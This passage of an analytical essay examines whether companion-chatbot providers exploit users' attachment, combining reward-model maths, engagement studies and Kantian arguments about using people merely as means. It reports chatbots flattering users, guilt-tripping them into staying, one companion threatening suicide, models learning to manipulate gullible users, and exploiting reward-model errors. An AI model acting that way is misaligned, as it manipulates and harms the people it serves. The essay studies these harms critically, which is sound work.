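- x is the conversation so far, and y is a reply to it.
- π is the chatbot in training, treated as a rule that gives every possible reply a probability.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply.
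- E is the average over many conversations and the replies the chatbot gives in them.
- π₀ is the original model, before this round of tuning.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from the original model's. It is zero if they are the same.
- β is a positive number that sets how much the drift counts against the chatbot.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a chatbot can exploit these mistakes to earn high scores without giving better replies. The penalty limits this by keeping the chatbot close to the original model, which already works. It does not directly protect users' welfare, and if the original model already produces messages urging people to stay, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

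A provider can also leave the chatbot unchanged and rank its replies. The chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Whichever method the provider uses, it can then run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their engagement.

### A worked example

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and the chatbot has only two possible replies. The warm reply wishes her good night. On average, it leads to 0.4 further messages and raises her welfare by 2 points on some agreed scale. The guilt-inducing reply says that the chatbot will lie awake missing her. On average, it leads to 5 further messages and lowers her welfare by 1 point.

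If the provider scores messages alone, the guilt-inducing reply scores 5 and the warm reply scores 0.4. If it adds welfare with a weight of w, the warm reply scores 0.4 + 2w and the guilt-inducing reply scores 5 − w. The warm reply then scores higher when 3w is greater than 4.6, or when w exceeds about 1.53. With a weight of 1, the guilt-inducing reply still scores higher, by 4 to 2.4. A provider could therefore say truthfully that it takes wellbeing into account and still choose the guilt-inducing reply every time.

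A chatbot can send guilt-inducing lines without anyone writing them on purpose. Suppose the original model produces one in 2% of its replies. The provider then has it draft four candidates for each reply and sends the one expected to draw the most messages from the user. If a guilt-inducing candidate always ranks first, the user will see one in about 8% of replies, or about 28% with sixteen candidates.

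Tuning can do more. The solution to the formula multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the score counts only messages, the share of replies that use guilt rises from 2% to 17% when β is 2, and to 67% when β is 1. If β is 1 and the score also includes welfare with a weight of 2, the share falls to 0.5%. At a weight of about 1.53, it stays at 2% because both replies score the same.

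The welfare figures are hard to produce in practice. Software can count messages, but somebody has to decide how to measure whether a conversation left a person better off, and users' approval is a poor substitute for that measure. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for wellbeing, points out that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to endorse whatever people believe as if that were the same as supporting them.

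The weight a provider gives to the user's welfare also doesn't show whether it uses her attachment. A provider may give her welfare a weight of 2 and still count on the warm goodbye to bring her back tomorrow. If the weight is 0, the provider ignores her welfare, but the guilt may keep her in the conversation through ordinary politeness, which would work just as well on a stranger.

### What companies say they are optimising for

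The company behind the companion app Chai described an early version of this process in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which called engagement and entertainment the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and, in one version, labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. They trained reward models on labels of this kind, had the chatbot draft four candidates for each reply, and showed the user the one with the highest score. They then followed separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

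| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. People came back more often when the chatbot gave replies they didn't want to replace, which seems to reflect ordinary quality more than an emotional hold on users. An extra second's delay also shortened conversations by 3%. Chai plainly intended to raise engagement, and Chai Research's *Applied Research* page still lists "monetization and engagement" as metrics that rise when its AI improves. None of this shows that the company intended to raise engagement through people's attachment.

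Meta's more recent work on social characters is similar. Nie and colleagues' stated goal is to increase both the breadth of engagement (how many people engage) and its depth (how much they engage). From July 2024 to April 2025, they released eight new versions to the public and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were, while predictions of whether users would continue helped select training examples.

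One version failed, reducing depth of engagement by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. The team then treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign, to protect engagement from a faulty reward model. Meta presents the product as serving wellbeing as well as entertainment, but the team lists steerability, safety and engagement as its criteria for judging the models.

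Training on a different signal can lead a chatbot to end conversations rather than prolong them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return in the second week. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily tuned version received 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role play, relationship support and companionship. It also scored about 16% lower on helpfulness and said "bye" in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.7%. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the assistant had learned to end conversations. An assessor who knows only that a provider "trains on engagement" therefore can't predict whether its chatbot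 will prolong conversations or cut them short.

Training on approval can also produce unintended manipulation. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of therapy-style conversations, only 2% of these users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions that implied they were gullible or over-dependent, and it encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. Adding safety examples to the training made little difference. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

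Real users do not come with descriptions like these, so the experiment shows what can happen but does not measure how often. It also shows why a provider's average results may look fine even when a few users have a very different experience.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an incentive to manipulate from an intent to do so. A system has an incentive if manipulation would raise its reward, even if it never manipulates anyone. The same distinction applies to companies. A provider that rewards its chatbot for users' approval creates an incentive to exploit dependent users, but the provider uses their dependence only if it intends to gain from it.

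### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's decision to release a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is well documented. On 24 April, the company began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the default model. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in the live test liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much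 focus on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said people who tried a new version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches this rate because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

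OpenAI therefore wanted people to return, and it released a version that made them do so. There is much less evidence that anyone there intended attachment to bring them back. The company withdrew the version quickly, which also suggests that it did not want to keep the flattery for the extra visits, although it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included in the same complaint about sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." If so, that supports a charge of recklessness, but it does not show that OpenAI used anyone's attachment.

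A message sent to OpenAI staff in October 2025 is more relevant. By then the company had studied its users' emotional wellbeing with researchers at MIT and found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. It had also replaced GPT-4o with a safer model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Turley does seem to have treated users' connection with the model as a way to get them to return. But "connecting" may have meant only that people liked the model, and an assessor would need to know what the company then changed and why.

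### What the chatbot's behaviour can show

Assessors outside the company will often have only conversations to examine. One behaviour researchers have measured in them is emotional mirroring, in which the emotion expressed in the chatbot's messages follows the user's. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 conversations that people had posted on Reddit as screenshots, and used software to score each turn for eight emotions. For every one-point rise in the user's joy score, the chatbot's joy score rose by 0.33 points. The figure was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger.

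The average similarity between the emotions in a user's message and those in the reply was 0.46, where 1 means an identical mix. Chu and colleagues tested whether this was greater than zero, but that test is easy to pass because their emotion scores cannot be negative. More convincingly, they found that chatbots and users in the same conversation followed each other's emotions more closely than randomly paired chatbots and users from different conversations. However, people tend to post unusual exchanges, so the sample may not represent ordinary use.

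Mirroring helps people bond with each other and may well help them bond with chatbots, but it is weak evidence that a provider intends the bond. Users were usually the first to express an emotion, and the chatbot followed, much as a good listener would. Chu and colleagues call the resulting emotional entanglement a by-product of training models to give replies that people prefer.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that language models become more sycophantic when a message has emotional context, and describes this as a strategic adjustment to sustain engagement. The strategy is an inference from how the models respond, and someone would still have to show whose strategy it is.

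More aggressive behaviour is harder to explain away. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Evidence from 16 people is enough to show that this behaviour occurs, but not what causes it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that possessiveness could come from training for engagement or from the jealous lovers in the fiction and online forums that models learn from.

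*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy and found manipulative cues in 8.8% of replies from models that the researchers had not explicitly steered towards manipulation, compared with 30.3% from models that they had. Appeals to guilt were among the most common cues. Companion apps may differ. But if the pattern is at all similar, a few guilt-inducing messages should make an assessor suspicious without being taken as proof that the product uses people's attachment.

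Hidden instructions are worth checking for the same reason. In *CogManip* (2026), when researchers changed the objectives they gave one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, its mix of manipulative tactics also changed. They recommend auditing system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives a chatbot, which users normally do not see.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests a way to find out whether a companion's pleas to stay work because users are attached to it. He distinguishes the comfort people get from a companion from the urge to look after it. A companion that acts distressed when someone leaves, as audited apps have done, appeals to both, because the user would be giving up a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. He predicts that such pleas will work better on people who are more attached. A provider could check this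 in its own records by comparing how often the pleas keep new and long-standing users from leaving. Attachment is probably the reason if the pleas work mainly on long-standing users, though politeness or curiosity may explain an equal effect on both groups.

### Grading the evidence

The table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest. An assessor should try to get some evidence from the first two rows before concluding that a provider uses people's attachment.

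| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff state that they want users to bond with the chatbot so that they stay or pay | The provider intends to use attachment | Whether it acted on the intention |
| Staff learn that a behaviour works through attachment and keep it for that reason | The provider uses attachment from that date | Who made the decision, if the records are incomplete |
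| Reward signals, weights and system prompts | What the provider was trying to increase | Whether it meant attachment to be the way |
| Live-test results for new and long-standing users | Whether attachment raises engagement | Whether anyone at the company noticed |
| Prices and sources of revenue | The provider has a motive | Whether it acted on the motive |
| The chatbot's behaviour alone | Something needs explaining | Whether anyone intended it |

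Weaker kinds of evidence can be more convincing together. A reward for return visits proves little alone, and neither does a test in which pleading with users to stay works only on long-standing ones. But if the same manager approved the reward, read the test results and released the pleading version, it is hard to believe that attachment was a side effect. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a regulator demands them, an employee discloses them or a lawsuit makes them public. If a provider refuses to share them, the assessor should record the question as unanswered, since companies also keep training details secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

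Mira, the invented companion, tells users on the last day of their subscription that it is frightened of being alone. The company kept the line after an analyst found that people who received it renewed more often. The company appears to have chosen to profit from attachment, and comparing renewals among new and long-term users would help test this. If the whole increase came from people who had talked to Mira for months, and the managers knew this when they kept the line, the company was using their attachment. But if the line raised renewals just as much among people who had joined that week and hardly spoken to Mira, it may have worked mainly by reminding them that their subscription was about to end, and a plain notice might have done as well.

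## Deciding whether users are used merely as a means

Once an assessor has found that a provider uses its users' attachment, the third step of the test is to decide whether the provider uses those users merely as means. Philosophers disagree about what "merely" requires, so the assessor's conclusion about whether a provider has wronged a particular user can depend on which account the assessor adopts.

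Most of the debate goes back to one example in the *Groundwork*. A man borrows money and promises to pay it back, knowing that he never will. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" and so cannot "contain the end of this action" in himself. The lender has agreed to make a loan, but the borrower intends to keep the money, and his plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

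Kant says that the lender can neither consent to what the borrower is doing nor share the borrower's end. Later philosophers have turned both points into criteria, but every criterion proposed so far has a counterexample.

### Sharing the end

Two people share an end if both have chosen to try to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several explanations of why a lender cannot share the end of a borrower who does not intend to repay. One is that it would be logically impossible, because a person who makes a loan expects to get the money back and so cannot also aim never to get it back. But a mugger's victim might happen to want to give him $100, fail to recognise him, and hand over the money only because he has a gun. Since she could share his end, this explanation wrongly implies that he is not using her merely as a means.

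Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* suggests another explanation, that the borrower prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's end. This explains the false promise well, but it also applies to lost hikers who secretly follow an experienced walker down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They prevent him from choosing whether to help them, and few people would call that a serious wrong. Papadaki proposes adding the condition that the person had a right to make the choice. That may exclude the hikers, but an assessor would then need to know whether users have a right to choose whether their attachment funds a company, which is close to the original question.

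Another possibility is that a person cannot share an end if doing so would be irrational because it would defeat another end that the person refuses to give up. A patient determined to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart for transplant. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (Kerstein, 2009) gives the counterexample of a tennis player trying to win a tournament. By this standard, he would be using his opponent merely as a means, since the opponent also wants first place.

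### Consenting to the use

In *Between consenting adults* (1985), O'Neill starts from consent, arguing that people can consent to something only if they could avert or change it by refusing. Deceiving or coercing them takes that possibility away. If a repairer lies about what is wrong with a customer's fridge, the customer can refuse the repair but not the lie, because he doesn't know about it. This account has trouble with a passer-by who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger, since the jogger cannot refuse either. One could add that the agent must have caused the inability to consent, but that would excuse a man who assaults someone a stranger has drugged.

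Korsgaard has a similar criterion: an action uses someone merely as a means if its nature makes it impossible for them to assent. Kleingeld objects in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that this is too narrow. Someone could agree to die so that a surgeon can give his organs to five patients, so by this criterion a surgeon who killed an unwilling man for his organs would not be using him merely as a means.

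Derek Parfit asks whether people could rationally consent, meaning whether they would have sufficient reason to agree if they knew the relevant facts and their answer would settle the matter. For Parfit, sufficient reasons include the good of strangers as well as one's own good. This has an alarming result in the organ case, where saving five lives might give the healthy man sufficient reason to agree. The surgeon might then not be using him merely as a means, even while he begs for his life. A provider could similarly argue that pressuring a few lonely subscribers funds free companionship for thousands of other people.

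Requiring actual consent, the obvious remedy, still seems too strict in small matters. If a woman on a sunny bench moves so that a stranger's shadow falls across her eyes, she uses him without his consent, but it would be odd to accuse her of wronging him. The requirement can also be too lenient, because consent obtained by deceit or manipulation may not count for much.

### Making the use depend on consent

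Kleingeld describes a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into agonising medical experiments that may benefit the rest of humanity. One prisoner cares so much about the greater good that he genuinely consents. The dictator had never thought of asking him, and she laughs when she learns that he consents. If his consent were enough, she would be using every prisoner except him merely as a means, even though she treats him exactly like the others and for the same reasons.

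Kleingeld concludes that the important question is how consent figures in the agent's reasoning. On her account, an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The agent uses the person as a means to the agent's own ends.
2. The agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent.

"Consent" here means the person's genuine, actual consent to serving the agent's end in that particular way. The dictator meets both conditions with every prisoner. She would still meet them if she experimented only on volunteers because that rule amused her, since she would drop it as soon as it bored her. A slave owner who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day gives them something they want, but he still decides whether they rest.

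Kleingeld supports this reading with other texts by Kant. In lectures from the period of the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a servant "must also will" the arrangement, and he later allows servants to end their contracts. An employer therefore needs the particular person's agreement to the particular job, even when following a policy that everyone could accept, such as offering fair terms.

To give genuine consent, a person must also be competent and mature enough to do so. They must know what end they will serve, how the other party plans to use them and what this will require of them. Kleingeld compares this with medical research, where researchers have a duty to make sure that volunteers understand the study and take part willingly. A researcher who doesn't check has failed in her duty even if every subject would have been willing to consent.

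A bad reason for acting does not always make the action wrong. Kleingeld imagines a man who searches parks for unconscious joggers because he wants to become famous for saving lives. If he finds one, he uses her merely as a means, but he should still give her CPR. Similarly, an assessor should welcome a provider's decision to remove a guilt-inducing message, even if the provider did it only to avoid bad publicity.

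### Duties that consent cannot waive

Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that consent-based criteria condemn some acceptable ways of using people and permit some wrong ones. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives an example of the first error. Before leaving home, you look out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. You are using them, without their consent, to decide how to dress, but you have done nothing wrong.

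Fahmy also thinks the unconscious jogger is a counterexample to Kleingeld's view. Kleingeld replies that an ordinary rescuer does not use the jogger at all, because saving her life is the end and CPR is the means. Fahmy answers that the rescuer can hardly carry out this plan without the jogger. Fahmy's argument is stronger, but the dispute matters little here, because users' attachment plainly has a role in the plans of any provider that reaches the third step.

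Her other criticism matters more for companion chatbots. Some duties are consent-sensitive, meaning that the person they are owed to can waive them. Taking your car is theft unless you lend it to me. Other duties are consent-insensitive, and Fahmy argues that Kant's duty to respect people is one of these, because Kant thinks nobody may give up their own claim to respect. She also mentions Peter Schaber's proposal that exploiting people wrongs them even if they agree to it. To identify consent-insensitive duties, she borrows a test from the legal theorist Victor Tadros. If it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for a certain purpose, it would also be wrong for me to do it to you for my purposes, with or without your consent.

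On Fahmy's own account, we use people merely as means when we use them in a way that violates either kind of duty to them. Looking at coats violates no obvious duty to the people in the street, and the rescuer is carrying out a duty to help someone who temporarily cannot make decisions. To apply this account, an assessor must already know what a provider owes its users. Fahmy accepts this and compares it to coercion, where nobody can tell whether a threat is wrongful without knowing the rights of the people involved. It is still a considerable drawback here, because people dispute what a provider owes a lonely customer.

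In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn rejects every version of the consent reading. The German verb in the false promise passage, *einstimmen*, is closer to "align" than to "consent", and in most of the twenty other passages Kahn collects, "consent" makes little sense. He adds that a servile person may willingly agree to be nothing but a tool for someone else. He thinks people must judge each case from the agent's intentions, character, culture and circumstances, rather than replace consent with another criterion.

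This may well be the right way to read Kant, but an assessor has to give a provider reasons that it can check and answer. Kleingeld's account is the best starting point because it concerns the rule by which the provider decides whom to use and how, and the provider controls that rule. The assessor also needs Fahmy's point, because a provider could ask everyone's permission to do something that permission does not excuse.

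### Four users of the same companion

Whether a chatbot uses people merely as a means depends heavily on which account of that idea we choose, as an invented companion called Mira illustrates. When a user's subscription is about to end, Mira says it is frightened of being alone. Suppose the company's managers knew that this line worked through users' attachment and kept it for that reason. A help page explains this accurately, but nothing during sign-up mentions it. Everyone receives the line, including these four users.

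- **Amir** has read the help page. He knows why Mira says it is frightened, finds the line charming and is happy to pay.
- **Beth** has not seen the help page. She assumes that Mira says whatever will make it good company.
- **Carl** is lonely and has read the help page. He has tried to cancel three times, and each time Mira's message has changed his mind.
- **Dina** is ten and told the app that she was eighteen.

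The table shows whether the company uses each of them merely as a means.

| Criterion | Amir | Beth | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user logically cannot share the company's end | No | No | No | No |
| The company prevents the user from choosing whether to contribute to its end | No | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
| The company's end defeats one that the user will not give up | No | Depends on her plans | Yes | Depends on her plans |
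| The user cannot consent, because they cannot knowingly refuse | No | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
| The user could not rationally consent | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| The user has not actually consented | No | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
| The company does not make the use conditional on consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The use violates a duty to the user | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes |

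The company's use of Amir is wrong only on Kleingeld's account, in the second-last row. The company sends him the line because he subscribes, and would send it even if he hated it. His position is like that of the dictator's volunteer, though the stakes are far lower.

Some philosophers would say Amir has no complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who threatens to tell colleagues that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly all of them already know, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat as a bad joke and gives him the leads. Some think he has used her merely as a means. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, would say he has only revealed a bad attitude.

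Both views are partly right about Amir. He has lost nothing he cares about, so the company hardly owes him a refund. But the assessor is judging the company's rule, which also applies to Beth and Carl, and Amir's good humour doesn't make the rule any better. For the same reason, a survey showing that most users enjoy the line would be a weak defence.

Amir's enjoyment may also be an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. McLeod (2003) argues in *Mere and Partial Means* that a woman's wish for a man to treat her as a sexual object may not make the treatment harmless if she formed the wish by adapting to a sexist society. Someone who has been alone for years might similarly come to like a companion that clings to him. McLeod doesn't conclude that anyone should force people to want something else, which could itself be oppressive. An assessor can believe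 that Amir enjoys the companion and still ask whether the company prefers its customers to have nobody else.

Parfit's criterion is least convincing in Beth's case. If Mira gives her good value for $12 a month, she would have sufficient reason to agree to the line, and the company would probably pass. But this answer depends on imagining that Beth knows something she was never told, and if she complains, it will be because nobody told her.

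Carl is the hardest case. He knows what the company is doing, nobody threatens him, and he can cancel in two taps. If consent only has to be informed and uncoerced, he seems to consent every month. The encyclopedia describes a similar but grimmer case, in which a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and he does not threaten her, yet many people would say that he uses her merely as a means.

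The criterion of conflicting ends explains Carl's case better. He wants to stop and the company wants him to continue, so they cannot both succeed. His renewals are also hard to treat as consent. A person must be able to withdraw consent, and Mira's message arrives on the day Carl is deciding whether to do so. If the message manipulates him into renewing, the renewal can't show that he agreed to receive the message.

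Dina's case is simpler because she is too young to give the consent that Kleingeld requires. The company may reply that it believed she was eighteen. On accounts that focus on the agent, a reasonable belief that someone has consented can count in the agent's favour, but the company's belief is no longer reasonable if Dina keeps telling Mira about her primary school teacher. Fahmy thinks we owe protective care to people who cannot yet decide for themselves. Dina's parents may permit many things for her benefit, but it is hard to see how their permission could cover frightening her into renewing.

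The company could change most of these verdicts by explaining the line to adults before using it, offering the same companion without it, and not using it on anyone who declines or later changes their mind. If it did this because the choice belongs to its users, it would no longer be using Amir merely as a means. Beth would know enough to choose. Carl might still have a complaint if the company can see that he is trying to leave, and Dina should not be a customer.

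Nobody outside the company can be sure that it respects consent on principle. The best evidence is how it acts when respecting consent hurts its business. If it asks users for permission until too many refuse, and then hides the question, it never treated their consent as a requirement.

### What terms of service can cover

Most providers would say that every user consents by accepting the terms of service. This may answer some complaints. A user who has read that the subscription renews monthly can't object to a second payment. But the lender in Kant's example also agreed to make a loan, when the borrower was really taking money he knew he could not repay.

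Terms of service can show consent to the use of attachment only if they describe that use. A clause stating that the company "may personalise content to improve your experience" doesn't name the company's end. A clearer clause would state that the companion will express distress when a subscription is about to end, because attached users are then more likely to renew. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers each application of it. For example, someone who accepts "messages that encourage you to stay" may well expect a cheerful reminder rather than a companion that begs.

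Describing the practice in the terms of service may not be enough for informed consent. Kahn notes that in medical ethics, an agent-centred account of informed consent requires the doctor to provide enough information, while a patient-centred account requires the patient to have it. Long terms that few users read can at best meet the agent-centred standard. Even that is doubtful if the provider knows how few users read them, since Kleingeld expects the person seeking consent to follow a procedure designed to make sure that people understand.

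Even clear terms that a user has read have limits. Ten-year-old Dina cannot genuinely consent by ticking a box. An adult cannot promise never to withdraw consent, at least if companion chatbots are like Kant's servants in this respect. If Fahmy is right, no wording can waive a duty that does not depend on consent, so a clause permitting the company to exploit loneliness would be worthless.

It is useful to ask a provider what happens to a user who refuses. If the user gets a companion without the behaviour, consent makes a real difference. If refusing changes nothing, the provider doesn't have consent from anyone. If the user cannot join, consent still makes a difference on Kleingeld's account, because the company does not use people who refuse. But a provider that introduces the same condition two years later, when leaving would mean losing a companion the user loves, is asking for consent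 under much worse circumstances.

### Advertising inside the conversation

An advertisement that a companion chatbot passes off as friendly advice is the clearest case of a concealed end. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes how a chatbot could sympathize with a user who sounds insecure and then recommend a beauty product. A chatbot imitating a dead relative could suggest things to buy that recall the relative. Figueroa wrote that companion chatbots had not yet fully adopted such advertising, although OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

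The recommendation is structured much like the false promise. The user takes it as advice from something on her side, but the provider is paid to make it, and the plan depends on her not knowing this. Kleingeld reports Korsgaard's observation that a lender who sees through a false promise can no longer accept it as a promise and can at most pretend to. Likewise, a user who sees through the recommendation can no longer accept it as disinterested advice. Even if the product is excellent and every statement about it is true, she has not agreed to what the provider is doing. Among the criteria above, only those based on logical impossibility and rational consent leave much room for a defence.

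Selling within the conversation is not always so well hidden. Figueroa discusses an experience that Claire Boine reported in 2023. Within three minutes of downloading Replika and after only sixteen messages, Boine received the message "I miss you… Can I send you a selfie of me right now?" The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and prompted Boine to subscribe to reveal it, although Boine had chosen the friendship setting. The price made the commercial purpose obvious by the end, but the message that led to it looked like affection. Boine could consent to the purchase but had no chance to refuse the sales approach that came before it.

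Labelling an advertisement removes much of the deception, but Figueroa wants a firm separation between companionship and commerce. People looking for comfort do not listen as they would to a salesperson, and small purchases can add up without their noticing. That is a good reason for caution, but consent-based accounts do not support a complete ban, since some adults would knowingly accept a free companion with labelled advertisements. These accounts do require the label to disclose if the system waited until the user was upset to show the advertisement, because "sponsored" only means that somebody paid.

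### A formal version

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) wrote a version of Kant's principle that a computer can check. They wanted to use it in robots, but it can also make an argument about a product explicit. Whoever applies it describes an action, its consequences, what causes what, which consequences are the agent's goals, and whom each event affects for better or worse. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

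Suppose that a company has its companion send a comforting message so that a woman will renew her subscription. The model contains:

- an action, *send*;
- two consequences, *comforted*, which happens if *send* does, and *renews*, which happens if *comforted* does;
- one goal, *renews*;
- two effects on people: *comforted* is good for the woman, and *renews* is good for the company's owner.

The agent treats someone as an end if at least one of the agent's goals is good for that person and none is bad for them. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of treating someone as a means. On Reading 1, the action must bring about something that affects the person and helps cause one of the agent's goals. On Reading 2, the action need only have a direct consequence that affects the person. The action is permissible if everyone the agent treats as a means is also treated as an end.

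The woman is a means on both readings, because the message comforts her and her comfort leads her to renew. She is not an end, because the only goal benefits the owner, not her. The action is therefore impermissible, even though she feels better and nobody is worse off. Lindner and Bentzen reach the same verdict about Bob, who gives Alice flowers only because her pleasure will make Celia happy.

The readings would differ if the woman had a flatmate whom she kept awake by talking to her companion. The flatmate's lost sleep would do nothing to bring about the renewal, so the flatmate would not be a means on Reading 1. She would be a means on Reading 2, and because no goal is good for her, the action would be wrong on her account too. Reading 1 is closer to the test's second step, which defines using a person in a way that excludes people who suffer only side effects.

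If the company adds the woman's comfort to its goals, Reading 1 permits the message. That is reasonable if the company really has this goal, but anyone can write a goal into a model, whether or not the company has it. An assessor could ask whether the company would still send comforting messages to people who were certain to renew without them.

The model distinguishes Carl from Amir. Renewing is bad for Carl, who is trying to stop, so one of the company's goals affects him negatively and the company does not treat him as an end, however much it also intends to comfort him. But the model cannot distinguish Amir from Beth, because it does not represent what users know or whether they consent. It is also very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen accept that it requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among their goals. The model is better for identifying which assumption two people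 disagree about than for giving a final verdict.

### Partial means

The test so far assumes that a company either uses someone merely as a means or does not. McLeod argues that this leaves out most cases of objectification. Feminist writers had concentrated on women whom men treat wholly as objects, such as a candidate for a philosophy job whose interviewer stares at her breasts throughout the interview. McLeod thinks it is more common for an interviewer to take a candidate seriously as a possible colleague while also showing an inappropriate interest in her body. He treats her only partly as an object, but this can still be wrong.

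Another of her examples comes from a fertility clinic. Staff praised a patient's response to a drug that induces ovulation but paid much less attention to the fifteen pounds she had lost from the stress of treatment. They gave her wellbeing some weight, but too little compared with their success at getting her pregnant.

Many providers may care about their users to some extent, but not enough. For example, a provider might count a user's welfare when scoring replies, but give it so little weight that a guilt-inducing reply still scores highest. An assessor who treats concern for users as a matter of degree can say that this provider treats her better than one that gives her welfare no weight, and can also say how much more weight it should give.

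McLeod argues that objectification differs from disrespect because it can be harmless, whereas disrespect cannot, and because people can be disrespectful without making anyone into an object, even in their own minds. This is a reply to the objection that treating people with too little regard is just disrespect, and that calling it objectification exaggerates. The reply shows that the two are different, but not that every half-hearted provider objectifies its users. Counting on a customer's fondness to outweigh her wish to leave is closer to treating her as a tool than sending her a rude customer support reply, which is disrespectful.

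McLeod's degrees do not give providers a defence against Kleingeld's charge, because McLeod and Kleingeld use "merely" differently. For McLeod, someone is a mere means if the other person treats them wholly as an object. Parfit similarly says that we treat someone merely as a means if we regard them as a mere tool and would treat them in whatever way best served our aims. He doubts that this is always wrong. A gangster may regard the woman who sells him coffee as a tool, but if he pays and leaves, he has done nothing wrong in buying it. Likewise, a cynical company may do nothing wrong in its dealings with customers it regards as tools, if it deals with them honestly.

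The opposite case is more common in business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a borrower who makes a false promise but would not have done so if the loss were likely to bankrupt the lender. The borrower has some concern for the lender, but on Kant's view he still uses the lender merely as a means. Similarly, if Mira's managers switched off the frightened message for users who seemed suicidal, they would deserve some credit, but they would still be using Beth merely as a means.

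## Checking each form of thing-like treatment

The fourth step of the test is to ask, for each of the ten features of objectification, whether the provider treats its users that way. An assessor can answer that the feature fits, partly fits or does not fit.

*Understanding Objectification* (Papadaki, 2012) gives a reason to check each form even after the third step has settled whether the provider uses people merely as means. Nussbaum thinks instrumentality is especially bad because it denies a person's humanity and tends to lead to further abuses. Papadaki replies that Nussbaum compares the extreme form of instrumentality with mild forms of the other features, such as when two lovers who respect each other briefly surrender their autonomy in bed. She argues that all seven of Nussbaum's features deny a person's humanity in their extreme forms. If she is right, a provider could pass the third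 step and still treat people as things.

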